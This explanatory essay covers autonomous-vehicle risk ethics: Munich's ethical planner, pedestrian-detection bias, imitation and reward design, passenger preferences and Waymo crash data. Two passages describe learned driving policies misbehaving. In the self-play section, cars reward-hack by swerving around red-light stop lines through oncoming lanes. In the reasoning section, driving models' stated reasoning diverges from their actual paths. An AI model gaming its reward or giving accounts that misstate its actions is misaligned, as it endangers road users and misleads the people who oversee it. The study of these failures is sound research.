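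Finally, a cap rules out any manoeuvre that exposes someone to more than a fixed amount of risk. With a cap of 1.9 the car must shift, and with a cap of 1.5 it may neither shift nor hold its line, so it has to drop back. One objection is that the outcome depends entirely on the cap, and nobody knows how to choose it. But speed limits already reflect a judgement about how much risk is acceptable for the sake of mobility, and an explicit cap would at least let people argue about it. Current regulation gives little guidance. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025), UN and EU rules require the absence of unreasonable risk, while the German regulation is ambiguous and in places seems to assume no risk at all.

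### A planner that uses all five

At the Technical University of Munich, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp turned these principles into working software, which they describe in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022). Their planner estimates the risk each candidate trajectory poses to every road user it has detected. It sorts the trajectories into four levels of validity and chooses only from the highest level available.

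The probability of a collision comes from a neural network that predicts where other people will go. The planner rates harm from 0 to 1, depending mainly on how abruptly a collision would change a person's speed:

change in A's speed = B's mass ÷ (A's mass + B's mass) × speed at which A and B meet

If a 1,500 kg car doing 50 km/h hits a cyclist from behind, and the cyclist is doing 15 km/h and weighs 90 kg with the bike, the cyclist's speed changes by 33 km/h and the car's by 2 km/h. Geisslinger and colleagues used American crash data to estimate the probability of serious injury from such changes, with separate models for people inside and outside vehicles. They deliberately left out age, gender and property damage.

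The cap comes first. A trajectory that exposes anyone to more than the maximum acceptable risk is only allowed if there is no valid alternative, and in that case the planner ignores time and comfort and considers risk alone. Otherwise, it adds the costs of delay and discomfort to a risk cost that contains the other four principles:

risk cost = w₁ × average risk + w₂ × average gap between people's risks + w₃ × (greatest possible harm)^γ − w₁ × responsibility discount

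In the lane example, moving from the centre towards the truck raises the average risk from 1.1 to 1.15 but reduces the gap from 1.8 to 1.3. If the worst possible collision is equally harmful in both positions, the third term cancels out. With equal weights and no discount, the other two terms add up to 2.9 in the centre and 2.45 near the truck, so the car shifts towards the truck. It would stay in the centre only if average risk had more than ten times the weight of the gap.

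The third term is the planner's version of priority for the worst-off. It depends on the greatest possible harm, however unlikely, whereas the rule in the lane example used the largest risk. Because possible harms are often large and collision probabilities are tiny, this term would outweigh everything else if the exponent γ didn't shrink it. A possible harm of 0.2 counts as 200,000 millionths if γ is 1 but only 2.6 millionths if γ is 8, so this seemingly technical setting determines whether the principle dominates or barely matters.

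The responsibility discount applies to people who break traffic rules and to drivers who could run into someone from behind. Motor vehicles also get a small discount whatever they do, because their mass endangers others. Geisslinger and colleagues keep the discount below 100% and say the planner will not try to increase a responsible person's risk for no benefit. The formulas as written don't guarantee this. They average the risks over everyone in the scene but only sum the discounts, so with four road users, a discount of more than a quarter would make the planner treat a person's risk as a benefit. Averaging the discounts too would fix this.

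### Who gained and who lost

The researchers compared their planner with a selfish one, which minimises only the risk to its own car, and a standard one, which ignores risk. All three drove through 2,000 simulated urban, rural and motorway scenarios in the United States, Europe and China. Some were recordings of real traffic, and others were built by hand to be dangerous. The researchers set the four weights equal but switched off the responsibility term.

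Most risks were close to zero with all three planners, so the comparison focuses on the 100 highest values for each group. Other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, faced much lower risks from the ethical planner than from the selfish one. The car's own risk was about the same or slightly higher, but any increase was smaller than the reduction for pedestrians and cyclists. They still faced more risk than people in vehicles because a collision hurts them more.

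The simulated crashes only partly support this. Total harm to pedestrians and cyclists was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to inaccuracies in their risk model and the small number of crashes. Both explanations are plausible, but the crashes are a more independent test than the planner's risk values. Those values come from the same model the planner uses to choose trajectories, so it was bound to do well on them.

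Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to a summary by later researchers, they argue that the planner takes some principles out of context and combines principles that can directly oppose each other, and that it is unclear how the planner resolves the conflicts. The weights do resolve them in a narrow sense, as in the lane example. But Geisslinger and colleagues chose equal weights only for the experiment, and they leave the proper weights and the cap to a future social consensus. *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023), a follow-up by other researchers, keeps the general approach and concentrates on predicting movements more accurately.

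### Risk from the other person's seat

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, arguing that planners calculate risk only from the information available to their own car. A car that overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in may have exact predictions of both vehicles' paths, so its planner rates the move as safe. But the other driver has not seen the car coming and may swerve or brake.

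They say that Geisslinger's planner accounts for no such asymmetries. This is too harsh, since the planner's harm formula gives the cyclist a much larger change of speed than the car. They are right about uncertainty, because the planner does not account for how well other people can predict what the car will do.

Tolksdorf and colleagues calculated two risks for each pair of road users, one from the car's perspective and one from the other's. They tested three planners in 683 scenarios at T-junctions, at merges and on a Californian motorway. The egoistic planner minimises the risk from the car's perspective, the altruistic planner minimises it from everyone else's, and the collective planner minimises the average.

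Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective planner raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. The researchers also measured the combined risk and found it equal or lower in every comparison, which can't be inferred from these percentages because their baselines differ. The purely altruistic planner did worst because it put the car in much more danger without making others consistently safer than the collective planner did.

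The car lost very little time under the collective planner. In each type of scenario, it drove within 2% of the distance it covered under the egoistic planner. Under the altruistic planner, it drove up to 11% less far at T-junctions. At one merge, the collective planner had the car accelerate into a narrow gap when other drivers could predict its movements well, and slow down to take a larger gap behind them when they couldn't. This resembles the claim by Waymo's David Margines that predictable cars can be both quicker and safer, although the researchers set the car's predictability by hand.

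In their study of the slow cyclist, Suryana and colleagues judge a path by whose reasons it serves instead of by who bears the risk. The tight pass came out best when they gave equal weight to the policymaker, the driver and the cyclist, although the cyclist is the only one of the three it puts in danger. Giving each viewpoint equal weight can therefore leave people very unequally protected.

The researchers also included a "balance function" to stop designers from ignoring anyone. It multiplies the score by a number that is 1 when all three people have equal weight and falls to zero if one of them has none. If the driver gets 60% of the weight and the other two get 20% each, the scores fall by more than half. The function lowers the scores of all four trajectories by the same proportion, so it serves as a warning to the designer but never changes which trajectory ranks first or gives the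 cyclist extra room.

### What simulation cannot show

In both the Munich study and the 2026 one, the simulated road users follow fixed paths whatever the car does. A real cyclist might wobble when a car comes close, and a real driver might brake to let it in. Because the simulated road users don't react, Geisslinger and colleagues could not test responsibility, which is partly meant to discourage people from stepping in front of cars they know will stop.

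The simulations also cannot confirm the probabilities. Checking a model's estimate that a pass carries a risk of two in a million would take many millions of real passes, and a few thousand scenarios chosen for their difficulty give little evidence of how often each one happens. A planner that shifts risk correctly in rare emergencies might make ordinary trips slightly worse. No simulation can establish that equal weights are fair, so researchers have started asking people what they consider fair.

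### How people divide the risk

Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, gave 1,807 people in Germany a task much like the lane example. Each participant moved a self-driving car left or right between two other road users in 99 small steps. They learned that a collision was very unlikely but would kill everyone involved, and that moving closer to one vehicle made hitting it more likely. Red bars showed how the probabilities changed. The middle position gave the lowest overall probability of a crash.

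When each of the other cars had one occupant, people put the self-driving car almost exactly in the middle. When one car had more occupants, people moved the self-driving car away from it and towards the other, accepting a higher chance of a crash to make the worst crash less likely. The shift was modest. With five people in one car and one in the other, the average position in the fitted trend was 61 on a scale where 50 is the middle.

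Some participants had to imagine sitting in the self-driving car. They moved it to about 58, which is not significantly different, even though every step away from the middle made their own death more likely. In earlier surveys about certain death, people had wanted their own car to protect them regardless of the harm to others. Krügel and Uhl suggest that people are more generous when they have a good chance of surviving, just as someone might enter a burning building to save a child if they expected to get out.

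To check that these people had understood the danger to themselves, the researchers invited 108 participants back. When asked where a collision was least likely, 99 correctly chose the middle.

The result is still based on an imaginary trip, so Krügel and Uhl propose repeating the experiment with participants who lose real money if their car crashes. The sample matched the German population in age, gender and region, but it excluded everyone who had misunderstood the task. An earlier version of their paper, *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (2022), reports that 4,104 people took part and fewer than half answered both control questions correctly. It also reports that people shifted the car less when doing so meant moving left. The researchers suspect a habit from German motorways, where drivers in a traffic jam must keep a corridor free for ambulances next to the leftmost lane. If so,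 participants' choices partly reflect how they learned to drive, rather than a moral preference.

Cyclists got slightly more room than a car with one occupant, but the difference was too small to rule out chance when there was one person on each side. Cyclists' greater vulnerability cannot explain the difference, because every collision in the experiment was fatal. In *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (2025), the same researchers surveyed almost 11,000 people in eight countries and found no country where cyclists got a bonus beyond what their vulnerability justified.

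Preferences were also very similar across the eight countries, whereas in the Moral Machine they varied between countries. Part of the reason may be that the German task, at least, didn't show people's age, gender or social position, so it left out most of what the Moral Machine's visitors had disagreed about.

These experiments support weighing the severity of a collision as well as its probability, which a planner that only avoids collisions doesn't do. Participants accepted more risk to themselves when it spared a larger number of other people. But nobody asked them about the trade-off in the lane example, where moving towards the truck shifts risk from one cyclist to one passenger and slightly raises the total risk, so the experiments don't settle that case.

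In *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, participants stated how high the risk to pedestrians would have to be before they would have the car endanger its driver instead. This threshold rose with the driver's risk, but more slowly, so participants were willing to protect pedestrians who were in somewhat less danger than the driver.

### Inequality that nobody chose

A planner can divide risk unequally even if its designers never meant it to. Goodall gives the example of a car that stays farther behind vehicles that do a lot of damage in a collision. These tend to be heavy, so a larger share of the remaining crashes would involve small, cheap cars, whose owners are more likely to be poor. Crash data can have a similar effect. Geisslinger and colleagues adjusted their harm model to treat impacts on either side of a car alike, because the crash records would otherwise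 have biased it against the front-seat passenger.

The most basic inequality arises in detection, before the car plans its path. None of the five principles protects a pedestrian whom the software hasn't detected, because the calculation leaves out that person's risk. Detecting some people later than others also puts them at greater risk. In the earlier example of a child who steps out 14 metres ahead, a car doing 25 mph stopped 0.6 metres short. If the software took a tenth of a second longer to recognise a child than an adult, the car would hit the child at about 6 mph.

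In 2019, Benjamin Wilson, Judy Hoffman and Jamie Morgenstern of Georgia Tech tested standard detection software on street images in which they had labelled pedestrians' skin tone. In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, they report that the software was less accurate for people with darker skin, and that neither the time of day nor pedestrians being partly hidden explained the difference.

*Bias Behind the Wheel*, a larger study by Xinyue Li and colleagues first released in 2023 and later revised, tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 images. The detectors missed children more often than adults, by about 20 percentage points. The first version also reported a gap of 7.5 points between people with dark and light skin, and this gap grew in low light and low contrast. The revised abstract focuses on age, adds a gender gap at night and no longer mentions a skin-tone gap. The study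 had almost six times as many labels for age as for skin tone, so its evidence about children is stronger than its evidence about skin tone.

Children are also smaller than adults, and small figures are harder to detect in any photograph. This may explain part of the gap, but it doesn't reduce the risk to children.

These researchers tested detectors that anyone can download, on single camera images. A robotaxi's cameras capture a pedestrian in many images a second, and it may also have radar and laser scanners, which don't depend on skin colour or daylight. Missing someone in one image matters little if the software detects them in the next. We therefore can't tell from the figures how many children a Waymo or a Tesla would fail to detect in time. But the figures are a reason to find out, since a company's overall detection rate can be excellent while its rate for children at dusk is poor.

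Finished cars can be tested directly. In January 2025 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, published night-time tests of automatic emergency braking in three ordinary cars, using a dummy that crossed the road. Two of the cars hit the dummy in more than 80% of runs, and reflective strips like those on road workers' clothes often kept them from slowing at all. The third car avoided it in all but one run. Because cars can differ this much, an average over public detectors is a poor guide to any particular car. The same kind of test, with child-sized and adult dummies of different skin tones, could measure how far away a robotaxi starts to brake for each.

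## What a car learns from human drivers

Planners such as the one from Munich divide risk using formulas that an outsider can read. An end-to-end policy instead learns its trade-offs during training, from recordings of human driving, scores that engineers assign to good and bad outcomes, or people's opinions about how a car should drive.

### Copying recorded drivers

Imitation learning trains a driving policy to reproduce what human drivers did in recorded situations. A car first records what its cameras see, along with its speed and route, and what its driver does next. During training, the network receives the recorded situation and proposes an action. The training program measures how far this is from the human's action and adjusts the network slightly to reduce the difference. After many repetitions, the network also produces plausible actions in situations that nobody recorded. *Learning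 energy-efficient driving behaviors by imitating experts* (2022) gives the objective as a formula, which in words is:

choose the network settings that minimise the average distance between the policy's action and the human's action

This formula has no term for safety or the law. If the driver in a clip ran a stop sign, running it counts as correct. Passing a cyclist 30 centimetres closer than the human did is scored no worse than leaving 30 centimetres more room.

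Imitation also works poorly in situations that recordings rarely cover. Human drivers rarely crash, so recordings contain few examples of how to get out of dangerous situations. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), researchers trained a policy to imitate more than 100,000 miles of city driving. It did well in situations that the recordings covered thoroughly, but in the most challenging ones, a policy that also learned from a simple reward had over 38% fewer failures.

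### The 0.5 percent claim

In August 2023, Tesla's Elon Musk livestreamed a drive with version 12 of FSD, the company's first end-to-end version. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) reports Musk saying that no line of code made the car stop at stop signs or give cyclists room. Ashok Elluswamy, who was in the car, said Tesla's data showed that only 0.5% of people actually stop at stop signs. Musk said the company had specially trained the software to obey them because regulators insisted. About a year and a half earlier, Tesla had recalled a feature that deliberately rolled through stop signs. The special training had not fully worked, because at one junction the car slowed without stopping and drove over the stop marking.

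Ordinary imitation would not have produced full stops. Suppose that 99.5% of drivers roll through a stop sign at 3 mph and 0.5% stop. If training minimizes the squared difference between the car's speed and the drivers' speeds, the car learns the average, 2.985 mph, and rolls through every time. Counting each clip of a full stop 199 times would give stops and rolls equal weight, but the average would be 1.5 mph, which is still a rolling stop. With that weighting, a network that learns how likely each action is, instead of averaging them, would stop about half the time. To get a car that always stops, Tesla would have had to remove nearly all the rolls from the training clips or add some other training signal.

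Independent observers have found many more full stops than Tesla did. McKelvie, who watched drivers in Quebec between 1979 and 1985, found that 12% to 33% stopped completely when there was no cross traffic and 59% to 78% when there was. In a 2000 study by Hendrick, 82% of drivers without cross traffic stopped at a sign that local people considered appropriate and 37% at one they considered unnecessary. More recently, Bicycle Colorado's *Driver Behavior Study* used cameras to record about 49,000 vehicles at junctions across Colorado and found that nearly half of the drivers at stop signs treated them as yield signs. Bicycle Colorado campaigns for stricter enforcement and its partner in the study sells enforcement technology, so neither had a reason to understate the problem.

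Different definitions of a stop may explain much of the gap. A car's sensors can distinguish 0.3 mph from zero, but someone at the roadside would probably call both a stop. Tesla may also have counted only drivers who halted before the line. Without Tesla's definition of a stop or details of its sample, the 0.5% figure is weak evidence of what people consider normal. The studies do support Elluswamy's broader point that a network trained on unfiltered human driving would learn to roll through stops.

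A network trained on human driving would also learn when to roll through stop signs. InTrans' *Evaluating driver behavior at rural stop-controlled intersections* (2022) describes recordings from volunteers' cars in six US states. At all-way stops, drivers were 7.6 times as likely to stop or roll, rather than drive straight through, if another driver was waiting on a different approach. A network that copied this habit would slow down more reliably for other cars than for the sign, which would be dangerous if it failed to detect another car.

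### Choosing the clips

Musk also said that large amounts of mediocre data do not improve driving. Someone therefore has to choose the good driving or write a program to select it. Suppose engineers collect clips of left turns and discard every one in which an oncoming driver had to brake, which removes the pushiest turns. If they then discard clips in which the driver behind honked, they also remove many of the most patient turns. Together, these filters, which look like quality control, determine how large a gap the car will wait for.

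Weighting clips has the same effect. If an engineer counts each clip of a wide pass round a cyclist ten times, the car gives cyclists more room, and its passengers spend more time waiting for a chance to overtake. Some developers use a benchmark to choose the clips. According to *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), one training method searches for trajectories that do well on the score later used to rank planners. The car then learns any trade-off built into that score.

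In *Article 39*, its case for approval of FSD in Europe, Tesla says the network imitates "high quality and safe driving from humans". Tesla also asks for permission for the car to exceed the detected speed limit in certain cases to suit the surrounding traffic. In 708 randomly selected European samples in which the car was over the limit, Tesla reports that the car drove no faster than the median surrounding vehicle in 98% of what Tesla calls high-speed cases.

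Tesla trained its cars not to copy human drivers' rolling stops, but it is asking regulators to let them copy some speeding. Tesla could not have based this distinction on the recordings of human driving.

These choices now affect all of FSD's driving. Tesla moved city driving to an end-to-end network in early 2024 and the rest at the end of September, according to Fortune (2025).

### Training on a reward

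In reinforcement learning, the car learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator. After each short step, the training program gives it a number called the reward, for instance a small positive one for progress and a large negative one for a crash. The program adjusts the policy to make actions that led to a high total reward more likely. A reward is in effect a cost function with the sign reversed. However, a planner calculates its cost function on the road, while a trained policy has the reward's trade-offs built into its network and no longer calculates them.

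*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews 19 published papers that used rewards to train driving policies, and studies ten of them in detail. At least 13 of the 19 rewarded the car for a particular way of driving as well as for good outcomes. One paper penalised every lane change, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. Knox and colleagues recommend rewarding outcomes and letting the policy learn how to achieve them.

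They also compared three simple trips, in which the car reaches its destination, crashes halfway, or stays parked. Anyone would rather leave a car parked than send it to a certain crash, but seven of the nine reward functions they could check scored the crash higher.

To find out how much crash risk each reward would accept, they calculated the probability p of completing the trip at which driving and staying parked score the same:

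score for staying parked = p × (score for a completed trip) + (1 − p) × (score for crashing halfway)

They then converted p into a distance:

distance per crash = (p ÷ (1 − p) + 0.5) × length of the trip

Each reward favours driving if the car's crash rate is below a certain threshold. Even the strictest of the nine would favour driving if the car crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing game, and they say that reward should not be judged by real-world standards.

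Researchers can defend a low crash penalty as a training aid. An untrained car crashes constantly, so a realistic penalty would teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers could start with a small penalty and raise it to its proper value as the car improves. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had instead adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. As a result, how heavily their cars weighed a crash against other goals depended on a number chosen because it made training work.

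### Do newer rewards do better?

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) designed a much simpler reward in *CaRL*. The car earns up to 100 points for completing its route. If it hits something, the drive ends and it loses one point. Lesser faults, such as speeding, reduce the points it earns while they last. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives 100 points for arriving and takes away 50 for a collision. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) give a quarter of a point for each waypoint the car reaches, up to eight waypoints per trip. At their highest setting, they take away two points for a collision at 10 metres per second.

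The table applies Knox and colleagues' test to these figures. It leaves out the smaller terms for speed, smoothness and lane position, and the second reward's terms for distance.

| Reward | Completed trip | Crash halfway | Parked | Crash rate at which driving still pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaeger and colleagues | 100 | 49 | 0 | Any, even a crash on every trip |
| *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* | 100 | −50 | 0 | Up to one per trip length driven |
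| Sisask and colleagues | 2 | −1 | 0 | Up to one per trip length driven, or about 400 metres |

The first reward does not even rank staying parked above crashing. The other two do, but they allow crash rates that no passenger would accept. Including the omitted terms would change these crash rates, but the terms would have to be enormous to bring the rates near human standards.

Jaeger and colleagues kept the crash penalty small so that the car would not learn to stay put early in training. They point out that a car still gets the highest possible score by completing its route without breaking a rule. But a car on a real road always faces some risk, and the reward determines how much of that risk is worth taking. The number of points lost in a crash also depends on where it happens. A crash near the start loses almost all of the 100 points, while one near the destination loses little more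 than one.

A car trained with a lenient reward can still crash rarely. Sisask and colleagues modelled their reward on that of Gigaflow, an earlier system that drove more than three million simulated kilometres between incidents. A skilled car can usually avoid a crash without losing much progress, so the exact penalty seldom matters except in a tight gap, where avoiding a small risk causes a real delay.

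Some designers penalise danger before it becomes a crash. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) adds graded penalties for getting too close to other vehicles, based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. These penalties discourage near misses, but they also reward a way of driving, a practice Knox and colleagues warn against. If the penalties are too steep, the car may stay back even where closing a gap would be safer.

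### Rolling stops without human examples

Sisask and colleagues trained their cars by self-play, in which many copies of a policy drive on the same simulated streets and learn from one another's behaviour. The cars learned something like a rolling stop without any human recordings to imitate. The researchers tested one policy in another simulator and watched 117 stop-sign violations. They found that it stopped only when another vehicle was approaching. In 62% of the violations, it had nobody to give way to. In another 24%, it stopped for someone but in the wrong place, and in 14% it failed to stop and created danger.

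The team's map of Tartu, Estonia, did not distinguish stop signs from yield signs, so the reward did not penalize cars for passing either one without stopping. Stopping at an empty junction took time and earned the cars nothing, so they learned not to stop. Many human drivers have the same habit, presumably for the same reason.

The cars also exploited a gap in the reward at red lights. They lost points for crossing a red stop line, but the line covered only the lane leading into the junction. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers inspected, the car drove around the line through the oncoming lane. Engineers call this reward hacking. Jaeger and colleagues found a similar problem with an older reward, which gave the car points for being at the correct speed. The car sometimes learned to wait at a green light until it turned red, because standing still at a red light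 was an easy way to earn points.

Self-play can also produce cars that drive well only among cars like themselves. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), trained cars rarely crashed into traffic that drove as they did, but they did much worse when the other vehicles followed a different standard driving model. To address this problem, *SPACeR* (2025) adds a reward for behaving as a model of human drivers would. Even a little human data may help. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), policies trained on 100 maps caused a crash in 28.9% of tests, and adding 30 minutes of human driving cut this to 16.8%. But training on 10,000 maps with no human data lowered it to 3.2%, so human examples seem to matter most when the car has little other training.

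### What passengers prefer

A manufacturer could also ask people how they want to be driven. Many researchers had assumed that people want a car to drive the way they do, which would make a customer's own driving the ideal recording to imitate. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, with 15 students in a simulator. Each student first drove a 9.6-mile course. At a later session, they rode as passengers in simulated cars with four driving styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own. The researchers had disguised the student's own style with new scenery and smoother steering.

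Overall, the participants preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own. Depending on the task, 80% to 93% chose the style they believed was closest to theirs, but about half of them misjudged which style that was. Preferences varied with the situation. In one motorway task, several participants who had left a large gap when driving found the same gap excessive as passengers.

Fifteen students, almost all under 25, are a small and unusual sample. The simulator did not move, so they could not feel hard braking, and none of them were running late. Even so, the study gives good reason to doubt that recordings of someone's driving show what that person wants from a robotaxi. The study does not show what people outside the car would want.

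Newer methods make it easier to tune a car's style, but they differ in whose judgement they use. *Learning Personalized Driving Styles via Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) collects examples of a chosen style and rewards the planner for staying close to them. *StyleDrive* (2025) provides a large set of real drives with style labels based on rules, an AI model's judgement and human checks. *Drive My Way* (2026) uses a vision-language-action model, which takes in images and text and outputs driving actions. The model learns a user's long-term preferences and also follows instructions to drive conservatively or aggressively. Evaluators who watched video clips judged that it matched the requested style better than two earlier systems did, but they did not judge whether the driving was acceptable.

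*Driving Like Yourself* (2026) describes a method for copying individual drivers, although Basu and colleagues' results suggest this is the wrong target. It reports that copying them does not make the car drive worse. On one benchmark, the driving score rose from 58 to 70, but failures also rose from 1.1% to 1.6% of drives, an increase that may be due to chance but is not obviously negligible.

*RESPOND* (2025) describes software that turns a passenger's remark into a driving rule with a risk threshold. If the car proposes to keep its lane and speed and the passenger answers "Accelerate", the software can store a rule such as "if the risk in front is below 0.6, accelerate" and apply it in similar situations. It uses these personal rules only while its overall risk level is below 0.75, so the designers still set the outer limit. The stored rule generalizes from one expression of impatience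 on one road, and the passenger probably doesn't know that it depends on a risk level of 0.6.

### Do the stated reasons match the driving?

Some vision-language-action models generate written reasoning before they generate a path, such as "slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crossing." If this text were reliable, reading it would be the easiest way to learn a policy's priorities.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four models by editing their written reasoning. An edit might replace a sentence about stopping for a pedestrian with one saying the way was clear. They measured how far the planned path moved, subtracted the effect of a harmless rewording, and compared the result with the effect of blanking the cameras. For Nvidia's Alpamayo-1.5, changing the meaning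 moved the path 14% to 19% as far as blanking the cameras did. For AutoVLA and ORION, the average was about 3%, and deleting the text or replacing it with dots had a much larger effect than reversing its meaning.

A small response to the written reasoning is not necessarily bad for safety, because a car that can see a pedestrian should stop even if that reasoning is wrong. But it does mean the text explains the driving poorly.

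The researchers also checked whether the models' unedited reasoning matched the path that followed. When the reasoning gave a direction, left or right, AutoVLA's path matched it in 187 of 202 scenes on one set of test data. Alpamayo-1.5's path matched in only 71 of 155, no better than chance. Bends in the road may explain some of the mismatches, because the researchers compared only where the path ended, and a car that edges left on a right-hand bend still ends up further right.

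Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, found a similar problem in ten models faced with unusual situations such as accidents and roadworks. At least one stated action differed from the planned path in 50% to 97% of scenarios, depending on the model. This is a strict measure, because each scenario involved four steering and acceleration actions, and the models carried out between half and three quarters of them on average. Alpamayo 2 planned the best paths, but its path fully matched its reasoning in only 14% of scenarios. Hiding the reasoning from the part of Alpamayo 2 that plans the path made its driving very slightly better.

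When the stated and planned actions differed, the stated ones were usually better in eight of the ten models. Wagner and colleagues conclude that these models reason well but fail to turn their reasoning into a path, and they suggest having conventional software carry out the stated actions. For the two Alpamayo models, the planned path was usually better. Developers can also reward a model for doing what it has written, but *Commit2Drive* (2026) notes that this only encourages consistency, and that guarantees still come mainly from rule-based software outside the model.

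If a car writes that it is waiting to protect a cyclist, then, an investigator cannot assume that the cyclist is why it waited.

### Measuring a learned policy from outside

An outsider can test that by changing the scene. Manalu and colleagues used image-editing software to remove an object that a model had mentioned, such as a stopped truck, and ran the model again. The same technique could measure a trade-off. If a car takes four seconds longer to pass a junction with a cyclist in view than with the cyclist edited out, it is giving up four seconds for the cyclist. If the time is the same, something else caused its polite driving in that scene.

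Such a cause is quite likely. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) cites earlier work in which planners barely changed their paths when researchers badly corrupted the camera images, but reacted strongly to a false reading of the car's speed. A policy that mostly continues what it was doing will look patient when the car starts from a standstill and aggressive when the car is already moving fast.

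Another method, inverse reinforcement learning, works backwards from behaviour to the reward that would best explain it. *SocialTraj* (2025) uses it to infer how other drivers trade off safety, efficiency and comfort. The usual version assumes that a driver is more likely to choose a path the higher its reward:

probability of a path = exp(its total reward) ÷ (sum of exp(total reward) over all possible paths)

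Suppose a car can either take a gap in traffic or wait ten seconds. It takes the gap 73% of the time when doing so adds one in ten million to the chance of a serious crash, and 50% of the time when doing so adds two in ten million. These choices fit weights of 0.2 points per second of delay and ten million points per serious crash. Dividing the crash weight by the delay weight gives an exchange rate of 50 million seconds, or about 19 months, of waiting per serious crash avoided.

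Perception errors also distort this estimate. If the car underestimated the danger of the gaps by half, its true rate is twice the estimate. The method also finds only the trade-offs the researcher looks for. A researcher whose model has no term for frightening pedestrians will attribute the car's behaviour to something else.

An overall score may not show how severe a planner's crashes are. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* compares two versions of the same planner in simulation. The version that did better in the hardest tests was moving at an average of 5.27 metres per second when it crashed, compared with 1.95 for the other. At those speeds, it carried about seven times as much energy into a collision. The paper attributes its better results in those tests to a less safe driving style.

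Researchers can test a method for measuring trade-offs on a driving policy whose trade-offs they already know. Sisask and colleagues trained such a policy with many different crash penalties and made the penalty an input to the network, so a user can change the penalty and see how the driving changes. If a method cannot recover the penalty from how such a policy drives, researchers should not trust that method on a Tesla or a Waymo.

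## What crash records show about these trade-offs

Crash records show how many people the cars hurt on real streets, though they reveal a policy's priorities less directly than editing a scene does. Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that publishes its driverless mileage, as Axios notes, so it is the only one whose crash rate outsiders can calculate.

### Waymo's figures

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo's safety data hub compares the number of crashes these cars had, regardless of fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance.

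| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcyclist injured | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |
| Injury at a junction, between vehicles | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
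| Injury when one vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |

The counts in the first two rows follow from Waymo's percentages. The ranges, calculated here from those counts, account for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not for error in the human figures, so the real uncertainty is larger. The results have been stable. In a peer-reviewed paper on the first 56.7 million miles, Waymo's researchers reported reductions of 92% for pedestrians and 82% for both cyclists and motorcyclists.

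### The human benchmark

Waymo builds its benchmark from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out motorways. Two adjustments then raise the human crash rate. Waymo assumes that drivers fail to report 32% of injury crashes to the police, and adds these to the count. It also gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because dense areas tend to have more crashes per mile.

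Without the first adjustment, which adds unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The second, which limits the streets included, probably matters more. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), calculated human crash rates for whole urban areas without either adjustment. It found 1.27 injury crashes per million miles around San Francisco, while Waymo's benchmark for the city is 6.71. Adding unreported crashes would raise the IIHS figure only to about 1.9, so most of the gap probably comes from which streets are included.

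Waymo's approach is fairer in principle because it compares cars that drive downtown with people who drive downtown, but it relies on estimates of how far people drive in each small area. A harsher test is to use the unadjusted human rate, which is 1.49 injury crashes per million miles across the four cities in the IIHS study. Waymo's current rate of 0.67 is still 55% lower.

The benefit to cyclists is less certain. Waymo had nine crashes with injured cyclists, or 0.033 per million miles, compared with 0.050 police-reported cyclist crashes per million miles for human drivers in the IIHS study. With so few crashes, that difference could be due to chance.

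For their own comparison, Teoh and colleagues read the reports of Waymo's crashes from 2021 to 2024 and counted only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Only three involved cyclists, a rate 19% above that of human drivers, but the 95% range runs from 62% below to 269% above. Three crashes are too few to show with any confidence whether Waymo's cars crash with cyclists more or less often than human drivers do.

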